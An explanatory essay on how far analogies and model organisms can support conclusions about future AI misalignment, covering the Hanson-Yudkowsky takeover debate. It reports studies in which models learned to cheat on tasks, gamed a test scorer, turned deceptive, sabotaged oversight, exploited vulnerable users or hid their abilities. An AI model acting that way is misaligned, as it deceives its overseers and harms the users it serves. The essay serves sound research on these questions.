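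In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues studied what else changes when a language model learns to cheat in environments used to train commercial models. According to the summary in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), the model also became misaligned in safety tests and in realistic tasks. Effective remedies included more varied safety training and "inoculation prompting", which means openly permitting or requesting the unwanted behaviour in the training instructions.

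The second remedy, permission to cheat, leaves the reward for cheating unchanged. If it still changes what the model learns, the reward can't be the whole explanation. A character who cheats with permission is different from one who cheats against the rules, so the result fits the idea that the model is learning what sort of character it is. But Eshuijs and colleagues note that MacDiarmid's team used closed models and reported limited details of the training, which makes the findings hard to reproduce or generalise.

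OpenAI's result was milder. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks didn't become broadly misaligned, but they did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Both teams found effects beyond the cheating itself, though they disagree about how broad those effects are.

| Experiment | What training rewarded | What happened elsewhere | Cause that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
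| Coin moved | Reaching the coin | Agent ran to the end | A proxy, as in the evolution argument |
| Spare keys added | Opening chests | Agent collected useless keys | A proxy, as in the evolution argument |
| Narrow bad advice | Wrong answers in one subject | Malicious answers in others | A character from human writing |
| Cheating on tasks | Passing a faulty check | Deception and sabotage | A faulty reward, then probably a change of character |

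All four experiments support the modest conclusion that training doesn't determine what a system will do in new situations. Only the first two also support the mechanism in the evolution argument, and both used small agents playing games.

### Building a failure in order to study it

If researchers wait for a language model to misbehave on its own, they may not know what caused the misbehaviour or even whether it was real. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives this as a reason for using *model organisms*, models in which researchers deliberately produce a failure. The name comes from biology, where people study mice and fruit flies partly because they can breed them with a particular defect. To make an AI model organism, researchers usually train an existing model on examples of the bad behaviour, on invented documents, or on pairs of answers with the worse one marked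 as preferable. They can also reward the behaviour directly.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a model that gets worse when training succeeds. They taught a small open model to answer multiple-choice questions as either of two characters. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused questions labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. The model then played each character about half the time.

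Next, the team rewarded correct answers to questions with the label A. They didn't reward either name, but the model was soon answering as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B, even though the questions were identical apart from the label.

The mathematics is simple. Suppose character *i* has a share *w*(*i*) of the model's answers and earns an average reward *r*(*i*) in training. In the team's idealised version, the pressure on that character is

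*w*(*i*) × (*r*(*i*) − average reward of all characters)

Training favours characters that score above average and gradually eliminates all but the highest-scoring. The formula doesn't include what a character would do outside training. In another experiment, the team built a model that improved on tasks dated 2025 when trained on them, but still performed badly on tasks dated 2026 and 2027. Training on the 2026 tasks then fixed its behaviour on those tasks but not on the 2027 ones.

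Barzdukas and colleagues present these models as existence proofs and say that they may not closely resemble natural failures. The models are a counterexample to the view that rewarding good performance can only improve a model. But the researchers had to put Alice and Bob in the model before the reward could strengthen one over the other, so the experiment gives no evidence about how often ordinary training produces such characters.

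To estimate that, researchers would have to run ordinary training many times without building in the failure, and count how often it appears. The coin experiment partly meets this requirement. The researchers gave the agent no examples of ignoring coins, but they did put every coin at the end of the level. How much we can learn from it about ordinary training depends on how often such perfect coincidences occur there.

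A model organism can also have unintended defects. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 published models, each with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models followed their rules, but the quality of their conversation had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. A score for how natural their reasoning looked had fallen to 46.7%. Retraining them on pairs of better and worse answers repaired much of the damage.

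This affects what researchers conclude from them. In a second set of 19 models, one tool for reading a model's internal activity found the planted behaviour more easily in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Someone who tried the tool only on damaged models might wrongly decide that it was useless. The paper suggests moving a trained organism part of the way back towards the original:

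new connections = (1 − *q*) × original connections + *q* × trained connections

A smaller *q* gives a healthier model but a weaker version of the failure. A biologist testing a drug on a sick rat has a similar problem, since the result may be due to the sickness rather than the drug.

### The extrapolator's circle

Even healthy rats differ from people. In his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, the philosopher Daniel Steel asked how scientists can justify applying results from rats to people. They can't be sure that rats are a good model unless they know enough about people, but if they knew that much, they would apparently no longer need the rats. Steel called this problem the *extrapolator's circle*.

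One response is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a known reason why it shouldn't. Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that this makes extrapolation easier to justify the less we know. Bartha's test for analogies has the same weakness when the target is poorly understood.

Steel's own example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by moulds. They cause liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, and scientists couldn't ethically feed them to people. People exposed to aflatoxins did get cancer more often, but something else might have explained that. So researchers compared the steps by which each body handles the poison. The first step was similar in all three species. In the second, only mice were very effective at making the poison harmless. In rats, the remaining poison attached to DNA and caused a characteristic mutation, and human cells in a dish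 developed the same mutation. These similarities made the rat a better guide than the mouse to how aflatoxins affect humans.

Steel calls this *comparative process tracing*. It breaks the circle because scientists don't have to know the whole process in people. They only need to compare it at the points where a difference is likely and would change the result. Comparing a late step can also reveal differences in earlier ones that nobody can observe. In her review *Comparative process tracing*, Russo (2009) finds the approach promising but notes that different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of results, so a cause that has the same effect in two species may not work the same way in both. She also reports that Steel has accepted that his method is a form of reasoning by analogy after all.

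Researchers face the same circle when they reason from current models to far more capable ones, and in one respect theirs is tighter. Aflatoxin researchers had human cells and records of human illness. A future AI can't supply even a sample, so for now this resembles the case of the fluid and the black hole. What researchers do have is some idea of how developers will make it, and they can go through the proxy argument step by step:

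| Step | Likely to change in a more capable model? |
|---|---|
| Reward depends on behaviour, whatever the motive | Probably not, while developers score outputs |
| A proxy goes along with the reward | Depends on the tasks |
| The model later meets situations that separate them | Probably more often, as people give it more freedom |
| Developers notice and correct the error | Probably, if they can no longer follow its work or it recognises their tests |

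The last row may be AI's counterpart to the mouse's second step. In the coin game, anyone watching could see the agent run past the coin. A failure that developers easily correct in small agents might persist in a system whose mistakes they can't see, even if the first three steps were the same in both.

Corrections may also change the system they are meant to improve. Steel describes an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that allowed two rice harvests a year. Nearly everyone gained at first, but the quicker schedule made it worthwhile for landowners to rent harvesting machines, and poor villagers lost wages they had depended on. The project had changed the relations that made it look beneficial. Likewise, training a model against the misbehavior developers can see might make what they see a less reliable guide to what the model does elsewhere.

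Researchers can practise extrapolating by predicting the behaviour of larger existing models from smaller ones. The experiments of Eshuijs and colleagues show how this can go wrong. They trained 11 models, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion connections, to please simulated users, half of whom gave high ratings to advice that would harm them in the long run. They then measured how much more harmful the models' behaviour became towards those users than towards the rest.

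When the models acted as life coaches, the larger ones tended to do less harm. The rank correlation between size and harm was −0.84, where −1 would mean that every larger model did less harm than every smaller one. In two other settings, larger models tended to do more harm. The correlation was +0.81 when users asked a general chatbot about taking up a harmful habit, and +0.72 for flattering users' political views. Someone who had tested only the life coaches would have predicted the wrong direction in both. Further experiments traced the reversal to details such as the role given to the model and how clearly users' weaknesses showed.

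Even within the life-coach setting, one model of intermediate size resisted harmful behavior for the first half of its training, then became more harmful than two smaller models from the same family. The researchers suggest that its safety training worked at first and that, once it failed, the model's greater abilities made it better at exploiting users. These models are small by current standards, so the correlations may not hold for larger ones. But they are a good reason to distrust a trend in size when nobody knows its cause.

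### What the ape-language studies can teach

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute worry about an earlier stage of the inference, where researchers decide what a present-day model is doing. They compare research on *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

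Those attempts seemed to go very well. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". A gorilla called Koko learned over a thousand signs. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted the signs of his own chimpanzee, Nim. The videos showed trainers unknowingly prompting the signs they hoped to see. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs long and repeatedly asked for an orange, with no grammar. He had apparently learned that he would get food if he kept signing. The earlier researchers had cared for their animals like children and remembered the impressive moments, but they hadn't worked out how often such moments would occur by chance.

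Summerfield and colleagues find similar problems in research on scheming. In the often repeated story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him by claiming to be blind, a researcher had suggested the website and did the browsing. In a study of models that hide their abilities, the researchers had instructed the models to give wrong answers, so the result may show only that models follow instructions. A study of cheating at chess counted some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, when they might have been bad moves.

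Summerfield and colleagues also object to sinister cover stories in experiments. Suppose a model is told to finish a set of problems at all costs and then to shut itself down, and it sometimes carries on working, which might look like self-preservation. They suggest also giving a model equally contradictory instructions about which of two desserts to recommend. If it wavers just as much, the original result is evidence of how models handle contradictions, not of a desire to survive. They also doubt that "pretending" is the right word for a model that can play any number of characters and may have no true identity behind them.

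Their paper is itself an argument from analogy, but its claims about AI research can be checked directly. Anyone can look up whether a study of scheming had a control condition, and the answer doesn't depend on the comparison with Nim. Researchers can also run a model thousands of times and change one sentence of its instructions, whereas nobody could raise Washoe again with different trainers. Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who study AI scheming are good at publishing their data and code, and that some studies already have proper controls.

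Defenders of the criticised studies can reply that many were never meant to show how common scheming is. Summerfield and colleagues themselves quote one study, of insider trading by a model, that presents its single example as an existence proof. This reply is sound as long as nobody later cites the study as evidence of a tendency, which Summerfield and colleagues say often happens. They also accept that scheming is possible in theory, since flawed rewards produce unwanted behaviour and human writing is full of schemes that a model could copy. That possibility is a reason to publish early warnings. Missing a real danger could do far more harm than wrongly believing that a gorilla can talk, which justifies doing the research quickly but doesn't make a weak result stronger.

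A better experiment also tests a duller explanation of the same behaviour. OpenAI's Wang and colleagues trained comparison models on correct advice. Langosco and colleagues went further and compared the hypothesis that an agent moving through a grid was pursuing some goal with the hypothesis that it was following a fixed routine. When an agent walked to the place where its goal used to be, its path was millions of times more probable under the goal hypothesis. When an agent got stuck after starting from an unfamiliar place, they calculated only about a 7% probability that it had a goal. This method gives "pursuing a goal" a definite meaning, and an agent can fail the test. But the calculation requires a list of possible goals and soon becomes impractical in more complicated environments.

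Some evidence now comes from outside such experiments. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR and Redwood Research reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) that getting past the test's scorer seemed to motivate much of what OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident. No researcher had written a story to tempt the agents into this, so the complaint about contrived scenarios has less force here. But the agents were taking part in a hacking test, and we can't tell from the incident alone whether they had come to value high scores, had taken on the role of a hacker, or were taking their task too literally.

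The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has asked companies to investigate what "motives" lie behind such incidents and how training produced them. Companies could, for example, rerun the same task with copies of the model saved at different stages of training. If the cheating appeared only after long reinforcement learning on scored tasks, and persisted when the instructions clearly forbade it, that would favour a learned proxy. If the cheating disappeared when the agents were given a different role, the character explanation would be more plausible.

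## Fourth step: weighing several analogies together

Experiments on present-day models can make a bridge assumption about future AI more or less probable, but they rarely settle it. Anyone deciding how much to worry has to reason with a bridge that may or may not hold. For a single analogy, the probability of the conclusion is

P(conclusion) = P(bridge) × P(conclusion if the bridge holds) + (1 − P(bridge)) × P(conclusion otherwise)

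The evolution argument concludes that some future AI will pursue a goal its developers didn't intend, and its bridge is that training shapes goals in the way natural selection did. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the conclusion has a probability of 0.9 if the bridge holds and 0.3 if it doesn't. A sceptic who gives the bridge a probability of 0.2 gets 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42 for the conclusion. Somebody who gives the bridge 0.6 gets 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66.

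These two people disagree only about whether the analogy carries over to AI, and most real disputes are similar. Yudkowsky and Pope both know that people use contraception, but Pope denies that gradient descent shapes an AI the way selection shaped us. Byrnes and Belrose can agree that most children grow up decent and still disagree about whether what causes this has a counterpart in AI training.

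Refuting the bridge lowers the probability of the conclusion only to 0.3, because developers may also fail for reasons unrelated to evolution. If that figure is high to begin with, the analogy hardly matters. Someone who already thinks that rewarding a system's behaviour does not determine its goals might put it at 0.8. Raising the probability of the bridge from 0.2 to 0.6 then raises the probability of the conclusion only from 0.82 to 0.86.

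In some sciences, the system studied is almost certainly similar enough to the target to support an inference from one to the other. Dardashti and colleagues mention physicists who heat iron with a laser and squeeze it between diamonds to learn how well iron conducts heat in a planet's core. Few people would object to this inference, because the sample and the core are the same substance at matching pressure and temperature.

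### Can an analogy supply a probability?

The formula only combines existing probabilities, and many philosophers doubt that an analogy can supply them. A Bayesian changes a probability only in response to new evidence, and most comparisons between AI and evolution provide none.

We could invent another rule, such as raising our confidence a little for every good analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Bas van Fraassen to all such rules. Suppose Ann gives a conclusion a probability of 0.3 today, and knows that by next month she will have raised it to 0.5 just by going over the same comparison again. Today she considers 30 pence a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the conclusion is true, so she is willing to sell one for that amount. Next month she will be willing to buy it back for 50 pence. She loses 20 pence whether or not the conclusion is true, and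 she could have foreseen the loss.

Keynes tried to justify analogies by assuming that the variety in the universe is limited, so that properties come in a finite number of independent groups. He could then show that known similarities between two things raise the probability of a further similarity, but only if there are no known differences. Hesse pointed out that if there are any non-trivial differences, the probability in Keynes's system doesn't change, which would make every analogy about AI worthless. In 1974 she proposed assuming instead that our probabilities have a built-in bias towards generalising. But a purely formal assumption like this supports worthless analogies as much as good ones.

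The Stanford Encyclopedia describes three responses to this problem. The most cautious, which the philosopher Wesley Salmon defended, is that an analogy can justify giving a new hypothesis a starting probability high enough for later evidence to make it credible. Suppose an experiment favours a hypothesis by a thousand to one. A hypothesis that started at one in a billion rises to only about one in a million, which is still too improbable to take seriously. If it had started at one in a hundred, the same experiment would raise it to about 91%.

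Darwin seems to have reasoned about his theory in roughly this way. In a letter of 1860 he wrote that the analogy with domestic breeding, together with what was known of the struggle for existence, made natural selection "in some very slight degree, in itself probable". He then asked whether it explained a large number of facts. Some historians dispute this reading of his reasoning, but it is a good description of how much support an analogy can give a theory before the theory is tested against the evidence.

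On a more permissive view, people may revise their probabilities without new observations or a fixed rule. Archaeologists often do this when they reinterpret old finds, and physicists did it with black holes. In 1972 Jacob Bekenstein proposed that the area of a black hole's horizon is like entropy, a measure of disorder that never decreases in a closed system. Hardly anyone took him seriously at first, because a black hole that absorbs everything and emits nothing must have a temperature of zero, which ruined the comparison. Hawking's calculation then implied that black holes emit radiation and so have a temperature, and most physicists came to regard the horizon's area as a real entropy. Crowther and colleagues consider this premature, since nobody has observed the radiation. But unlike Ann, the physicists had a reason to change their minds, because the calculation removed a critical disanalogy.

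The last option is to collect new data from the source, as physicists do when they experiment on fluids that stand in for black holes. *What is so special about analogue simulations?* argues that such experiments can supplement the search for more direct evidence but can't replace it. AI researchers who train small agents are in a similar position.

Bartha thinks an analogy with no new data behind it can show only that an idea merits investigation. He starts from van Fraassen's principle that problems which are essentially the same must have essentially the same solution, and reasons that if two problems *might* be essentially the same, they might have the same solution. That argument doesn't produce a number. If Bartha is right, a person who says "0.66, because of evolution" has claimed too much, unless the 0.6 for the bridge came from somewhere else, such as knowledge of how training works.

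I find the formula useful even so, as a check on whether someone's opinions fit together.

Someone who gives the bridge a probability of 0.2 and the conclusion a probability of 0.9 must think the conclusion is at least 0.875 probable even if the bridge fails, and it is fair to ask them why.

### When several analogies agree

People often feel more confident in a conclusion when they hear several analogies for it, but how much more confident they should be depends on whether the analogies are independent. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.3 means odds of 3 to 7. If three independent analogies each double the odds, the odds become 24 to 7, which is a probability of about 0.77. If all three analogies rest on the same assumption, they count as one reason, and the odds double only once.

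| How the three analogies are related | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24 to 7 | 0.77 |
| Two share an assumption | 12 to 7 | 0.63 |
| All share an assumption | 6 to 7 | 0.46 |

The analogies with gorillas, ants and aliens all assume that AIs will be agents with their own goals and far more power than people. If that is wrong, all three fail together, even though they seem to come from different sources. Similarly, the hopeful comparisons with dogs and children both assume that trainers can see and correct what matters. A simple test is to suppose that one assumption is false and count how many of the analogies still hold.

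Experiments can share an assumption too. The fluid experiments all rely on the claim that fine detail doesn't matter to tell us about black holes, so adding more of them eventually stops helping. Dardashti and colleagues also proved that an experiment teaches us less about black holes when we are already more confident about the fluid's basic physics. They conclude that superfluid helium-3 would teach us more than a Bose-Einstein condensate. The same is probably true in AI, where another maze agent that learns a proxy adds little if everyone expected it to.

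### Choosing the analogy afterwards

Even doubling the odds once is too much if somebody picked the analogy because it favoured the conclusion. Suppose an analogy favours a conclusion with probability 0.5 when the conclusion is true and 0.3 when it is false. If we choose one source in advance and it favours the conclusion, the odds rise by a factor of 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67. If the conclusion's prior probability was 0.3, it becomes 0.42.

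Now suppose an advocate looks through ten independent sources and tells us only that at least one of them fits. The probability of finding one is

- 1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.999 if the conclusion is true
- 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.972 if it is false

The odds rise by a factor of only about 1.03, so the probability goes from 0.3 to 0.31. We learn almost nothing because the advocate would nearly always have found something.

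The full tally would be much more informative. If five of the ten sources favoured the conclusion, the odds would rise by a factor of about 2.4. If only three did, the odds would fall to about 0.44 of their starting value. An advocate could tell the same story about a chimpanzee either way, so critics of that comparison ask for all the relevant cases.

This can happen without dishonesty, because speakers repeat the comparisons that audiences remember, and most of us never hear about the ones they dropped. But the discount applies only when the evidence is merely that some analogy fits. If an advocate explains what produced the property in the source and why AI training would do the same, we can check each step. It then doesn't matter how many sources the advocate tried first, just as earlier failed attempts don't make a proof less valid.

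### Hanson and Yudkowsky on reference classes

Forecasters have the same freedom when they choose a *reference class*, a set of past cases whose record they use to predict a new one. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished 1 day before. When asked about earlier essays, they said they had finished those 1 day before as well. Psychologists call a forecast from the details of a plan an *inside view* and a forecast from the record of similar cases an *outside view*, which would have been more accurate for these students.

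In June 2008 Robin Hanson took an outside view of advanced AI in *Outside View of Singularity*. His reference class contained the few occasions when growth had suddenly become much faster. Yudkowsky later quoted the doubling times behind it:

| Era | Began roughly | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 600 million years ago | 34 million years |
| Human hunters | 2 million years ago | 230,000 years |
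| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 860 years |
| Industry | 200 years ago | 58 years at first, later 15 |

Hanson thought another jump might already be due, after which the doubling time would be between a week and a month. The table is consistent with a wide range of estimates. Doubling became roughly 150, 270 and 60 times faster from one era to the next, and dividing 15 years by those numbers gives anything from three weeks to three months. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, published the same month, Hanson acknowledged that a social and economic theory like his is less accurate and testable than one in physics.

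His main question was whether a single AI in somebody's basement could take over the world within weeks. He thought not, because with each new way of growing, the first to adopt it seemed to have gained less of an advantage. Britain, for example, started the Industrial Revolution but didn't gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe. He suggested three reasons for this trend. Fewer generations now pass in each doubling time, so a lead has less time to build up. People share information better, so others can copy an insight instead of being displaced by whoever had it. Economies also depend on one another more.

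Yudkowsky published *The Outside View's Domain* the next day, and Hanson took it as a reply. It is a dialogue in which Plato argues that waking comes from sleep, so life must come from death, and our souls therefore survive. His companion asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns down and doesn't relight. Plato can only answer that the resemblance to sleep is self-evident. The companion accepts outside views for writing textbooks and for Christmas shopping, where the same causes operate each time. When the causes differ, he thinks two people with rival reference classes have no way to settle their dispute, but if they argue about internal causes, they can at least derive predictions and test them.

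A day later, in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, Yudkowsky gave an example from AI. A computer chip adds because its designers understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would do it, not because its beads of solder resemble the beads of an abacus. He thought people who expected a neural network to be intelligent because it resembled the brain were relying on the same kind of resemblance. He wrote that such a network would not think unless it was as similar to human brains as they are to one another.

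That example has aged badly, because today's leading AI systems are neural networks. They differ from brains far more than brains differ from one another, and Yudkowsky was right that the resemblance proved nothing. But it was a useful hint about where to look, and his reasoning about how networks work inside led him to dismiss it.

Hanson made two replies that still seem strong. In *Parsing The Parable* he argued that uncertainty hurts both the outside view and the inside view. The first requires choosing which cases to include, and the second requires choosing which few causes to model and what values to give them. In November, in *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, he rejected the contrast between surface and deep similarities. A hammer and a mask may have similar colours and textures, and this similarity is superficial if we want to know how hard the hammer is to carry around, but it is what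 matters if we want to hang the hammer on a wall. He claimed that research on innovation and economic growth had identified the features that matter for forecasting AI, and that farming and industry shared them.

In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky answered that calling brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI all "singularities" nearly finishes the argument. We can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates either from the fact that it killed other people or from what we know it does to nerves and muscles. He thought Hanson's grouping already relied on an unstated causal explanation of the second kind, and he wanted Hanson to state it. Hanson replied that thousands of researchers had tested these economic concepts over decades. That is a real advantage over Yudkowsky's preferred concept, "optimisation", although none of those tests involved a self-improving AI.

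Yudkowsky returned to the problem in 2010 in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, which describes "reference class tennis". One writer had classed the expected AI revolution with prophecies of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson classed it with the rise of farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would class it with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and expect something far outside previous experience. Whatever happens, somebody will be able to say afterwards that their class was the obvious one. Hanson objected in the comments that he had offered many arguments besides the growth record and had never tried to end the discussion.

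A forecaster could try to average the analogies instead of choosing one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the probability of one project quickly gaining an overwhelming lead is 0 based on the failed prophecies, 0.05 based on past jumps in growth and 0.9 based on the origin of life. Equal weights give about 0.32. Putting 70% of the weight on growth, 20% on the prophecies and 10% on the origin of life gives about 0.13. Putting 70% on the origin of life, 20% on growth and 10% on the prophecies gives 0.64. The weights play the same role as the probability of the bridge, and there is no record of past cases from which to get them. The students' essays don't have this problem, because people who disagree about when the next essay will be ready would still look up the same earlier ones.

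Hanson's forecast is easier to examine if we set the class aside and look at his three reasons. A reader of his original post objected to the second, arguing that farmers and factory owners could hardly hide their methods from neighbours, but a company can keep an AI's code on its own servers, where it is very hard to copy. If the reader is right, information may spread more slowly this time, and the first to succeed could gain more than Britain did. Researchers can measure how long one AI company's advances stay out of its competitors' reach, and the answer bears on Hanson's forecast whether or not AI otherwise resembles farming.
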